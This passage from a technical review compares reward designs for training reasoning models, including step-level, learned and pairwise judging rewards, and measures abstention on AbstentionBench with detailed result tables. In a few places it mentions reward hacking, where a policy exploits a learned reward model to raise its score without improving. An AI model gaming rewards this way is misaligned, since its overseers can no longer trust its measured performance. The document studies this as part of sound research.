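| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The outcome reward in this comparison came from a model that predicted whether the answer was right. RLVR avoids prediction errors by checking the answer directly, so these results do not show that step-level rewards would beat it. The results also measure only final answers. Since the step labels came from sampled continuations, some of the gain could have come from steps like B's.

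DeepSeek's researchers decided against step-level rewards for DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that helped make RLVR popular. They gave three reasons in their report. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling does not scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better, and retraining the reward model in response takes more resources and complicates training. They did find step-level reward models useful for reranking finished answers.

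Tests of error-finding support the second reason. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues (2024) that existing step-level models typically failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticize a solution step by step. *BioPRM* (2026) still treats the limits of learned step verifiers as a reason to compare them with prompted critics. The finding is mildly encouraging for CPT, which trains a model to write criticism, but those critics examined steps and did not compare traces.

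Later methods address some of DeepSeek's objections. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two. PRIME derives step-level rewards from outcome labels, so it needs no separate labeling stage, and it updates the reward model on the policy's own rollouts. RL Tango trains the policy together with a verifier that writes out its judgments of the process, and rewards both according to outcomes. Updating the reward model makes it harder for the policy to exploit a fixed set of errors. But both methods learn from outcomes, so a trace like B starts with the wrong label.

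*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step-level models bring back the gameability that RLVR had removed from outcome rewards. It replaces them with checks that a program can run, based on the declared types of each operation's inputs and outputs. These checks need no step labels, and a policy cannot pass them by sounding persuasive. In the 16/64 example, however, checking types alone would miss the error, because crossing out the sixes takes in a fraction and returns a fraction, just as a valid simplification does.

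Judging the reasoning during reinforcement learning can still help, as it did in Ding and colleagues' trial run. The harder problem is getting judgments that stay accurate while the policy learns from them.

### A reward learned from expert traces

A reward model can also learn from examples of good reasoning, with no labels for steps or answers. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, train a discriminator to tell expert traces from the policy's own. The experts here are the people who wrote GSM8K's worked solutions. If D is the probability the discriminator gives to a trace being an expert's, its loss is:

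loss = −log D for an expert trace, and −log(1 − D) for a policy trace

The discriminator makes a prediction D at every token, and the reward for that token is log D − log(1 − D). A token with D = 0.73 gets a reward of about 1, and one with D = 0.27 gets about −1. The policy trains on these rewards while the discriminator keeps learning from the policy's latest traces.

This could penalize trace B without anyone labeling it, since experts rarely cross out digits. But the reward measures resemblance to the experts, which is only a proxy for soundness. For a whole trace, an ideal discriminator gives:

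reward = log(p_E / p_θ)

Here p_E is the probability that an expert would write the trace, and p_θ is the probability that the policy would. If experts write trace B 1% of the time and the policy writes it 20% of the time, the reward is −3.0. If training lowers the policy's rate to 1%, the reward for B rises to 0, although the trace is just as flawed. A sound trace would also get a negative reward if the policy wrote it more often than the experts did.

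Fanconi and colleagues added corrupted traces with flipped signs, altered numbers or swapped answers, and labeled them as non-expert so that the discriminator would not rely on style alone. This raised the single-attempt accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter Llama policy from 31% to 49%. An altered number could turn trace A into something like trace C, but none of the three corruptions produces an invalid method like B's.

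Training on answer checks did better for all four policies. The figures are accuracy on a single attempt at GSM8K problems:

| Policy | Answer-check reward | Reward learned from experts | SFT on expert traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80% | 51% | 54% |
| Llama 3B | 57% | 32% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 71% | 67% |
| Llama 8B | 73% | 49% | 55% |

The learned reward outperformed imitation of the same experts only on Qwen2.5-7B. It was more useful for choosing among 16 finished traces, where it helped both Llama policies but made no significant difference for the Qwen policies. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the reward's correlation with answer correctness was weak, at about 0.3, but higher than its correlation with formatting.

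Fanconi and colleagues also show traces in which the reward turns sharply negative at the first mistake. These examples suggest the discriminator can locate errors, but there is no count of how often it does. The tests of correctness use final answers, so they don't show whether the discriminator would reject B.

### Has anyone compared all three on the same data?

No published study appears to have trained an outcome model, a step-level model and a pairwise judge on the same traces. Feng and colleagues trained different kinds of judge on the same preference pairs, but did not train any on step labels. Li and colleagues compare CPT with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning that rewards abstention, but their main baselines don't include an outcome or step-level reward model.

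The most informative experiment is an older one by Lightman and colleagues, who trained small reward models on the same sets of solutions with three kinds of label. For the first, a larger step-level reward model labeled the steps up to the first error. For the second, the same larger model marked a whole solution as correct only if every step passed. The third came from checking the final answer.

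Step labels gave the best results for every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the larger model came second, noticeably ahead of answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between these last two to solutions like trace B, which an answer check marks as correct but the larger model can reject.

The experiment suggests that it helps to reject unsound traces that reach the right answer, and that it helps separately to know where the error is. A comparison label can reject an unsound trace B by ranking A above it, but it can't show where the error is, though the teacher's analysis might.

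However, the experiment measured how often each reward model selected a solution with the right final answer, and did not train a policy. A policy trained on written criticism of single traces, with each faulty step marked, might improve as much as one trained with CPT, or more. Without that comparison, CPT's results can show that judging pairs is useful preparation for a policy, but not that training on pairs works better than training on steps.

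## Do the gains last through later reinforcement learning?

CPT's last stage is reinforcement learning, which could erase the model's ability to judge reasoning because the reward does nothing to maintain it. Li and colleagues therefore tested their models after reinforcement learning, and also tested some of them before it.

CPT kept its lead over the usual pipeline after reinforcement learning, but for three of the four models, most of its lead in recognizing unanswerable questions existed before that stage. A control trained on the same number of ordinary examples came close to CPT at one model size and beat it on at least one test at two others.

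### The three training stages

The full pipeline has three stages:

1. **Comparisons.** SFT on the 70,352 CPT examples.
2. **Worked solutions.** SFT on 9,484 mathematical traces written by the teacher. These cover 4,742 problems, because each trace appears twice.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO on 10,659 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem.

Most problems in the last stage are hard. On two-thirds of them, fewer than 20% of Qwen3-4B's attempts were correct before any of this training.

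A correct, well-formatted trace earns 1.2, minus a length penalty that rises from 0 at 8,192 tokens to a maximum of 0.5 at 12,288. At 10,240 tokens, the same trace earns 0.95.

Every problem in this stage has an answer, so "I don't know" is never marked correct. It gets a reward of at most 0.2, for its format, while a well-formatted guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.3 on average. Over many updates, this could teach a model to answer when it should decline.

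Li and colleagues ran all three stages on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and on a Llama model with 3 billion. A fifth model, Olmo-3 32B, went through the SFT stages but not reinforcement learning, so its results can't show whether the gains last. The basic comparison is with SFT+RL, which skips the first stage.

### Testing mathematics and abstention

The mathematics score is the average accuracy on seven sets of problems: MATH-500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, and two years each of the American competitions AMC and AIME. Each set counts equally, so the four competition sets make up four-sevenths of the score, though they contain only 142 of the 1,588 problems.

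CPT is also meant to help a policy notice when its reasoning is too weak to support an answer. To test this, Li and colleagues used a benchmark that Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues introduced in *AbstentionBench* (2025). It combines 20 datasets in which some questions have a definite answer and others don't. A model should decline, or abstain, in six situations:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
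- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary fact.
- The user's intention is unclear.

One example is a question about how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. The right response is to ask for the weight or explain why it matters. Some of the math questions are GSM8K problems with everything before the final question deleted.

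Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without that training. The reasoning models often gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their traces. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem is unsolvable and still not abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tulu 3 models after each training stage, they found that RLVR made abstention worse, which is independent evidence of the problem that CPT is meant to reduce.

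Li and colleagues used 35,935 questions from the benchmark. Their reported rates imply that a model should decline about 47% of them. Only about 17% of the questions are mathematical, and every problem in CPT's training data has an answer. Any improvement therefore has to carry over from training that compares different solutions of solvable problems.

The evaluation uses two prompts. The Normal Prompt asks for reasoning and a final answer without mentioning the option to decline. The Abstention Prompt tells the model to decline if the question is unanswerable or rests on a false premise. Li and colleagues treat the Normal Prompt as the main test because users rarely remind a model that it may decline.

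The score is abstention F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's refusals that were right, with recall (R), the share of unanswerable questions that it declined:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

After all three stages, the 14B model has a precision of 92.5% and a recall of 51.8% in declining questions, which gives an F1 of 66.4. It is nearly always right when it declines, but it still answers almost half of the questions it should decline.

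A keyword search and a small OpenAI model classify each response as an abstention or not. Their labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 84 of 100 responses. They labeled 43 responses as abstentions, compared with the annotators' 33. The sample was deliberately chosen to include many apparent errors, so agreement over the whole benchmark is probably higher.

### Results after reinforcement learning

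The table includes the volume-matched control, SFT-80K+RL, which replaces CPT's comparisons with the same number of extra worked solutions.

| Model | Training | Mathematics | F1, Normal Prompt | F1, Abstention Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | SFT+RL | 67.2 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| | SFT-80K+RL | 65.9 | 64.4 | 72.4 |
| | CPT+RL | 69.4 | 66.4 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT+RL | 58.4 | 61.7 | 71.8 |
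| | SFT-80K+RL | 60.0 | 66.3 | 74.9 |
| | CPT+RL | 60.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT+RL | 54.2 | 58.6 | 72.5 |
| | SFT-80K+RL | 54.2 | 67.0 | 73.3 |
| | CPT+RL | 55.8 | 64.5 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SFT+RL | 21.6 | 45.4 | 55.8 |
| | SFT-80K+RL | 29.9 | 57.4 | 63.5 |
| | CPT+RL | 21.8 | 56.5 | 64.5 |

CPT+RL scores at least 5 points higher than SFT+RL on Normal Prompt F1 at every size. It also scores about 2 points higher on mathematics with the Qwen models, but only 0.2 higher with Llama. The Abstention Prompt, which adds a reminder that declining is allowed, removes most of the F1 difference at 8B and 4B because it helps SFT+RL much more than CPT+RL.

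The 5.6-point gain in F1 at 14B comes from recall, as CPT+RL catches 51.8% of unanswerable questions, up from 45.2% with SFT+RL. Precision hardly changes. The reported rates imply that CPT+RL wrongly declines about 3.7% of answerable questions, compared with 3.1% for SFT+RL, an increase that is small next to the gain in recall.

In mathematics, the 14B model improves on six of the seven sets and loses half a point on MATH-500. This consistency is encouraging, but about 80% of the 2.2-point gain comes from the four small competition sets. On each AIME set, CPT+RL gave nine more correct answers than SFT+RL out of 240 attempts (eight on each of 30 problems).

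### The control with as many examples

SFT+RL was trained on far fewer examples than CPT+RL before reinforcement learning, so CPT+RL's lead could come from the amount of training. SFT-80K+RL is a fairer comparison because its 79,836 worked solutions equal the total number of examples in CPT's first two stages.

The control's added solutions also cover the same problems as CPT's pairs. Those problems come from the same source as the reinforcement learning problems. Li and colleagues removed problems that the reinforcement learning set shared with the second stage, but they don't describe checking for overlap with the CPT set. The CPT models and the control may therefore have already trained on some reinforcement learning problems that were new to plain SFT+RL.

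CPT clearly outperforms this control only at 14B, where it leads by 3.5 points in mathematics and 2.0 in Normal Prompt F1. At 8B, the leads shrink to 0.6 and 0.5. At 4B, CPT is 1.6 points ahead in mathematics but 2.5 behind in F1. Li and colleagues give this F1 gap as 0.5 points in their text, but the scores in their table, 64.5 and 67.0, differ by 2.5.

On the 3B Llama model, the control is ahead by 8.1 points in mathematics and 0.9 in F1. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak mathematics, arguing that it needed worked solutions to fill basic gaps before it could benefit from anything else. That is plausible, since it scored only 17.0 before any of this training, compared with 40.1 for Qwen3-4B. If so, CPT is a poor use of examples for a model that can't yet solve many of the problems.

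The models did not all receive the same amount of reinforcement learning, however. The SFT-80K models repeatedly collapsed, with accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rising briefly and then falling. The 4B model's accuracy dropped from about 65% to 56% between steps 30 and 50. Li and colleagues tried limiting overlong rollouts, making smaller and more frequent updates, and changing the batch size and learning rate of the earlier SFT. None of these changes prevented the collapse, so they reported the best stable version of each model.

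For the 4B control, that version came from step 20 of reinforcement learning, compared with step 140 for CPT+RL and step 166 for SFT+RL. Stopping early may have raised the control's F1, because reinforcement learning had less time to make the model overconfident, but it may also have limited its mathematics performance. CPT's stability over 140 steps is itself a practical advantage, since the 4B CPT model had trained on as many SFT examples as the control.

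Another test of the 4B models gives a different result for how often they decline to answer. It has 458 questions, each with retrieved documents that may disagree. There is no single agreed answer to 230 of the questions, and the prompt tells the model to decline in such cases. CPT+RL declined in 35.1% of its attempts on these questions, SFT+RL in 31.6% and SFT-80K+RL in 17.9%. Their average scores over all 458 questions were 55.1%, 51.4% and 43.0% respectively.

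So the control's higher F1 on AbstentionBench at 4B does not carry over to disagreements between sources. But when there was no agreed answer, the original Qwen3-4B declined in 42.1% of attempts, more often than any of the trained models. Its overall score of 52.8% was only 2.3 points below CPT+RL's.

### What changed during reinforcement learning?

Li and colleagues say that CPT protects a model's willingness to abstain during reinforcement learning. A CPT-trained model could also finish with a higher score because it started with one. Comparing the Normal Prompt F1 scores before and after reinforcement learning shows how much each effect contributes. For the 8B and 3B models, the earlier scores can be calculated from the final scores and the reported changes.

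| Model | SFT, before → after | CPT, before → after | CPT's lead before | CPT's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 60.8 | 65.8 → 66.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 → 61.7 | 67.0 → 66.8 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 → 58.6 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 60.3 → 45.4 | 61.4 → 56.5 | 1.1 | 11.1 |

On the Qwen models, about two-thirds to three-quarters of CPT's final lead over SFT was there before reinforcement learning. The rest appeared because the SFT models lost 1.2 to 2.6 points during that stage while the CPT models hardly changed. With the Abstention Prompt, an even larger share of the lead was there beforehand, at 8.3 of the 8.7 points for the 14B model.

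The Llama model shows the opposite pattern. CPT's lead over plain SFT grew from 1.1 points to 11.1 during RL, because plain SFT lost 14.9 points and CPT lost 4.9. Plain SFT+RL ended well below the original Llama model, which scored 54.3. This is the strongest evidence that CPT protects abstention, but it comes from one model, which also did better with extra worked solutions than with CPT.

Li and colleagues did not report the same before-and-after comparison for SFT-80K, so we can't tell whether the protection comes from comparing traces or from much more SFT of any kind. On Llama, SFT-80K+RL finished at 57.4, slightly above CPT+RL and far above plain SFT+RL, which suggests that more SFT might be enough.

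The small drop for plain SFT at 14B is also uncertain, because the scores listed for that model before reinforcement learning are inconsistent. Li and colleagues report an F1 of 62.0, but their precision of 82.9% and recall of 47.2% give 60.2, which would turn the drop into a slight improvement. The precision is probably a misprint, since the share of questions that the model declined implies a precision of about 92%, which would put F1 close to the reported score.

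In mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the 14B CPT model's average from 64.2 to 69.4, 2.2 points above the 14B plain SFT model's. The detailed results don't give the plain SFT model's score before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of that lead already existed.

The reinforcement learning was also short. The Qwen models went through about 150 updates of 128 problems each, fewer than two passes through the training set. Li and colleagues think CPT's effect survived because reinforcement learning changed the policy only a little. If so, a longer run that changed the policy more could erase the effect.

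### Training models to decline

A more direct way to improve abstention is to train on questions that have no answer. Li and colleagues tested two versions of this. Abs-RL adds another round of reinforcement learning after SFT+RL, on 2,500 answerable problems plus 1,250 with missing information and 1,250 with contradictory premises. On unanswerable problems, the model is rewarded for the right kind of refusal, either "I don't know" or "False premise".

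Abs-RL improved on SFT+RL at every size but stayed behind CPT+RL with the Normal Prompt:

| Model | SFT+RL | Abs-RL | CPT+RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 60.8 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.7 | 64.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 45.4 | 56.0 | 56.5 |

Abs-RL did better when the prompt mentioned declining to answer. At 4B its F1 rose from 62.3 to 74.9, the highest of any 4B model in the main comparison. But the reported rates imply that with that prompt it refused about 18% of answerable questions, compared with 10% for SFT+RL and 9% for CPT+RL. Abs-RL had little effect on mathematics at 4B and 14B, and it used far fewer training examples than CPT.

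The other method, SUM-SFT+RL, teaches refusal before reinforcement learning. The teacher worked through mathematics problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact. Li and colleagues kept 23,056 traces that ended in a refusal and added 56,780 ordinary solutions to match the size of the other training sets. The model then went through the same reinforcement learning as CPT.

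SUM-SFT+RL achieved a higher F1 than CPT+RL with both prompts at 14B and 4B, the two sizes in this comparison. It paid for this with accuracy on questions that do have answers:

| Model and prompt | SUM-SFT+RL | CPT+RL |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, Normal Prompt | 76.7% | 85.2% |
| 14B, Abstention Prompt | 68.1% | 84.0% |

At 4B, SUM-SFT+RL was less accurate than CPT+RL by 10.8 points with one prompt and 16.0 points with the other. It also had a lower mathematics average at both sizes, scoring 67.2 against CPT+RL's 69.4 at 14B and 52.9 against 55.8 at 4B.

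A high F1 alone therefore does not make a model more useful. With the Normal Prompt, the 14B SUM-SFT+RL model declined 46.2% of all questions, which is close to the right share, but it declined many that it should have answered. It might still be the better choice for someone who considers an invented answer much worse than an unnecessary refusal.

The result also shows that training other than CPT can have a lasting effect on abstention. SUM-SFT's refusals came from the earlier SFT, and after reinforcement learning on answerable problems, the model still declined far more often than CPT+RL. Unlike SUM-SFT, CPT improved abstention without this large loss of accuracy.

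### How reliable are the differences?

Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars, but the number of questions in AbstentionBench allows a rough estimate of one source of error, the choice of test questions. If we treat the questions as a random sample, the difference in F1 between two 14B models has a standard error of at most about 0.5 points. The 5.6-point lead over SFT+RL is far too large to be explained by the choice of questions. That choice could easily explain CPT's 0.6-point rise during reinforcement learning and its 0.5-point lead over the control at 8B.

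This estimate leaves out the variation between training runs. Two models trained in the same way can differ because of the order of the examples or the rollouts they happen to sample. Without repeated runs, we don't know how large that variation is, and a lead of 2 points over the volume-matched control might disappear if both models were retrained. The published numbers are also somewhat uncertain, since the Abstention Prompt F1 of the 8B CPT+RL model is 72.2 in the main results and 70.5 in a later comparison.

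The ranking does not depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Li and colleagues tested the 14B models with six versions of the Normal Prompt, and CPT+RL came first every time, leading SFT+RL by 3.5 to 5.9 points and SFT-80K+RL by 1.1 to 2.0. One version, which began the model's response with "Let me think step by step", raised SFT+RL from 60.8 to 65.5 without further training. That closed most of the original gap to CPT+RL, although CPT+RL also rose, to 69.0, with the same change.

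Errors in the benchmark's labels are another possible problem. Li and colleagues found that four of their CPT models all disagreed with the label on about 11% of the questions they checked. In two datasets, on moral dilemmas and medicine, the rate was nearly a third. One medical question asks which operation removes the entire breast and offers mastectomy as an option. According to the label, a model should decline to answer because the patient's details are missing, but the question can be answered without them.

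Using CPT models to find suspicious labels could favour CPT. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by removing the two datasets entirely rather than picking out individual questions. With 31,750 questions left, the 14B Normal Prompt scores rose to 71.6 for CPT+RL, 69.7 for SFT-80K+RL and 66.0 for SFT+RL. CPT's leads of 1.9 and 5.6 points were almost unchanged, so the faulty labels in these two datasets do not explain them.

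All of these results come from the team that developed CPT. It has released its code and models, which makes an independent test easier.

### More data and larger models

Two further experiments suggest that CPT may benefit from more comparisons and can work on a larger model, but both stopped before reinforcement learning. The first varied the amount of CPT data for Qwen3-14B:

| CPT examples | Mathematics | F1, Normal Prompt | F1, Abstention Prompt |
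|---|---|---|---|
| 35,176 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 72.6 |
| 70,352 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 73.6 |
| 140,704 | 65.2 | 67.0 | 74.5 |

Training on half the data gave the same Normal Prompt F1. Mathematics and Abstention Prompt F1 rose by about a point with each doubling of the data. The largest set also drew half of its examples from a new source of problems and covered a much wider range of pairs, and training on it used twice the learning rate. Its improvement may come more from variety than from quantity, as Li and colleagues suggest.

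On Olmo-3 32B, CPT had a Normal Prompt F1 of 66.0, compared with 64.9 for plain SFT and 62.2 for SFT-80K. SFT-80K had the best mathematics average, at 70.7, followed by CPT at 69.1 and plain SFT at 68.9. Compared with plain SFT, training on more worked solutions improved mathematics but worsened abstention on this model, while CPT slightly improved both.

Computing time may limit larger experiments. For a 14B model on 16 Nvidia H20 processors, CPT took about 17 hours and reinforcement learning about 50, so adding CPT increased training time by roughly a third over reinforcement learning alone. These figures exclude the time needed to generate the traces and the teacher's verdicts, although later models can reuse the same comparisons.

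## Is it the comparing that helps, or any training in judging?

CPT trains the policy to judge reasoning traces in pairs, so either the judging or the pairing could explain its lead over SFT+RL. Other researchers have trained models to judge one solution at a time, and Li and colleagues built a baseline that learns from pairs but never writes a judgment. These experiments partly separate the two explanations, though each also changes something else.

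### Judging before solving, without pairs

In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. After SFT on worked examples, the model spent 145 steps of reinforcement learning on judging. It read a problem and one proposed solution, wrote an analysis, and ended with 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". It earned a reward when this verdict matched an automatic check of the solution's final answer. It then had 105 steps of ordinary RLVR, while another copy had 250 steps of ordinary RLVR on the same mathematics problems.

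The judging examples came from two models, which each wrote eight solutions to every problem. Duo and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a judge that called everything correct would get only half the available reward. They also favoured problems that the models solved some of the time, because these produce wrong solutions that are nearly right.

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems and on five other tests covering science, instruction following, coding, general knowledge and logic puzzles. It also includes a variant that stops after the judging stage and another that replaces the judging stage with an even mixture of judging and solving, then continues with ordinary RLVR.

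| Training after SFT | Mathematics | Other tests | Tokens per mathematics answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 74.5 | 22,600 |
| Solving only (250 steps) | 76.1 | 73.7 | 23,400 |
| Judging only | 75.9 | 77.8 | 22,400 |
| Mixture, then solving | 79.7 | 75.0 | 16,400 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8 | 78.1 | 14,800 |

Judging first added 3.7 points in mathematics and 4.4 on the other tests, for the same number of training steps. Half of the gain in mathematics came from one competition set, HMMT, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 70.0%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Answers to mathematics problems also became about 37% shorter, although the reward did not penalize length. Duo and colleagues report a 42% reduction by averaging the percentage changes on the five sets. They report no repeated training runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

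The model trained only on judging did about as well in mathematics as the model trained on solving for 250 steps, even though it never received a reward for solving a problem. On the other tests, training on judging alone produced nearly the whole gain. The higher mathematics scores and shorter answers appeared only when the model also trained on solving.

Duo and colleagues argue that judging should come first because the two skills interfere when optimized together. The mathematics results do not support this, since the mixture did just as well. The mixture fell behind on the other tests, mainly in coding (56.4% against 63.9%) and instruction following (80.4% against 86.4%).

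### What did this judge learn?

The judge's labels, like an outcome reward model's, come only from final answers. The judge therefore earns a reward for approving trace B, which crosses out the sixes, and nothing for rejecting it. So the improvement cannot have come from labels that separate sound from flawed reasoning among correct answers. CPT's gain in mathematics may not depend on such labels either.

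A reasoning model usually writes out long working, then a short, clean solution with the answer. Duo and colleagues showed the judge only the solution because they thought the full working was too long and distracting. *ReSI-Math* (2026) uses the same kind of answer-based label but gives its judge the solver's whole trajectory, along with the image if the problem has one.

Duo and colleagues' judge also differs from CPT's in having no reference answer. It can reach a verdict by solving the problem and checking whether the answers match, so some of its practice in judging may have been practice in solving problems. CPT's judge already has the answer, so it has much less need to solve the problem. The two methods could therefore both improve mathematical performance, but for different reasons.

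Duo and colleagues' results show that a model can benefit from judging single solutions before it trains on solving. They did not test abstention, so their results don't show that this would reproduce CPT's improvement in declining unanswerable questions.

### Other training on single solutions

CPT uses SFT on a stronger model's written criticism, whereas Duo and colleagues used reinforcement learning. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) used a training method closer to CPT's. They trained models to reproduce GPT-4o's criticism of single answers of mixed quality. On reasoning tasks, this worked better than SFT on correct answers, including answers GPT-4o had written. The advantage held when they changed the source of the answers or the model that wrote the critiques. Written criticism can evidently help a model solve problems without a second trace to compare.

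Reinforcement learning on verification alone can also improve problem solving. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to verify solutions solved problems about as accurately as models trained only to solve them. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did better with verification training on every benchmark. Training on solving did not improve verification as much.

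This agrees with Duo and colleagues' judging-only result in mathematics. However, the verification-trained models wrote much shorter traces than the models trained on solving, while Duo and colleagues' judging-only model wrote mathematics answers of about the usual length.

Training in judging alone looks less effective for code. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a model trained only on critiques did worse than one trained only by ordinary reinforcement learning. *Critique-Coder* suggests this is because the tests require solutions, which the critique-trained model had not practised writing. Mixing the two kinds of training worked best. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture scored 59.0 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points above the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning alone. It also led by 4.0 points on a set of logic tasks.

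So *Critique-Coder* and Duo and colleagues agree that adding judging to solving beats solving alone. They disagree about how far judging can replace it.

### An experiment in which solving hardly improved

Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, found almost no transfer from checking to solving. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on GSM8K problems. One copy learned to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones. The other judged one proposed answer at a time and learned to prefer accurate PASS or FAIL verdicts to inaccurate ones. Its training pairs were verdicts, so it never compared two solutions.

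Each model then solved new problems and checked its own answers:

| Training | Problems solved | Wrong answers it rejected | Right answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| Solving | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| Checking | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Nikazad and Ramanujan conclude that solving and checking are distinct skills, each of which needs its own training. But the table suggests another explanation. The checking copy may not have become much better at checking, since it rejected fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones.

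A standard measure from signal detection theory, d′, separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general readiness to reject:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. The d′ is 1.57 for the untrained model and 1.62 for the checking copy, so training mostly made the copy more lenient. If its judgment barely improved, the experiment can't show whether better judgment would have helped it solve problems.

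The checker also saw only the proposed answer, not the working behind it, so it had no reasoning to criticize. Training changed just 0.25% of the model's parameters over about 119 steps, and no reinforcement learning followed. The tests used only 350 problems for two of the models and 250 for the checking copy, so even the 3.5-point gain from training on solving could be due to chance.

The experiment still shows that a model can train on verdicts without getting much better at judging, so any study of this kind should measure judging as well as solving.

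### Pairs without judging

Li and colleagues' DPO+RL baseline trains on 70,352 pairs, the same number as there are CPT examples, but the policy only learns to make the preferred trace more likely. The table gives the mathematics average followed by abstention F1 with the Normal Prompt.

| Model | SFT+RL | DPO+RL, teacher's traces | DPO+RL, smaller models' traces | CPT+RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 67.2 / 60.8 | 67.3 / 63.6 | not reported | 69.4 / 66.4 |
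| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 / 61.7 | 58.5 / 59.2 | 59.3 / 61.4 | 60.6 / 66.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.2 / 58.6 | 50.5 / 56.6 | 54.8 / 61.5 | 55.8 / 64.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 21.6 / 45.4 | 18.3 / 52.6 | not reported | 21.8 / 56.5 |

In the main version, which uses the teacher's traces, DPO does worse than CPT on both measures at every model size, and at 4B it also does worse than plain SFT+RL on both. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn something from judging quality that they don't learn from raising or lowering a trace's probability.

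However, the data changed along with the objective. CPT used traces from Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, labeled by the teacher. For DPO, the teacher wrote all the traces, and simple rules supplied the labels. About 52% of the DPO pairs matched a correct trace with an incorrect one. The other 48% matched a short correct trace with a correct one at least 1.5 times as long, which teaches brevity but gives no information about which reasoning is sound.

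DPO also came after the SFT on worked solutions instead of before it, and it gave the policy no written analysis to learn from.

The second version of DPO shows how much the training data can matter. Its 67,822 pairs each contain a correct and an incorrect trace from the smaller Qwen3 models, with some traces drawn from the same pool as CPT's. With these pairs, CPT's lead over DPO at 4B fell from 5.3 points to 1.0 in mathematics and from 7.9 to 3.0 in F1. At 8B, the F1 lead fell less, from 7.6 to 5.4.

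Li and colleagues suggest that a small model can't easily reproduce a much larger model's traces. In their 4B runs, DPO on the teacher's traces widened the gap between preferred and rejected traces mostly by making the rejected ones less likely. Their explanation may be right, but the second version also dropped the pairs about length, so we can't tell which change helped.

Unstable training also complicates the comparison. The DPO models tended to collapse during reinforcement learning, as did the models trained on extra worked solutions. The test with conflicting documents used the 4B DPO model from step 60 and the CPT model from step 140.

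A cleaner control would have given DPO the same traces and teacher preferences as CPT. Li and colleagues decided against this because answer checks are less noisy, and because DPO would then depend on the quality judgments that CPT is meant to teach. Their DPO baseline is a reasonable practical competitor, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. CPT still beats the better DPO version by 3.0 and 5.4 points of F1, which suggests that pairs alone are not enough.

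### General training data

CPT's first stage might also help simply by giving the model more varied practice. To test this with a 14B model, Li and colleagues replaced the comparisons with 130,910 examples from the training data for Tulu 3. Nearly half were general instructions and a quarter were mathematical. The rest were mostly code and dialogue, with 4,000 examples about safety and refusal. The researchers removed prompts that matched the test questions. The replacement set came to about 110 million tokens, compared with roughly 150 million for CPT.

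Both models then had the same SFT on worked solutions. Li and colleagues tested them at that point, without reinforcement learning:

| Measure | General data | CPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 64.6 |
| F1, Normal Prompt | 67.1 | 65.8 |
| F1, Abstention Prompt | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions, Normal Prompt | 81.5% | 85.0% |

CPT did better in mathematics, by 2.8 points. Li and colleagues report a slightly lower score for it elsewhere, 64.2, which would reduce the lead to 2.4 points.

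The Normal Prompt result doesn't fit well with the idea that judging is what improves abstention. Compared with plain SFT at this stage, CPT raised F1 by 3.8 points and the general data raised it by 5.1. The refusal examples may have contributed, but the general data contained nothing like CPT's systematic comparison of traces.

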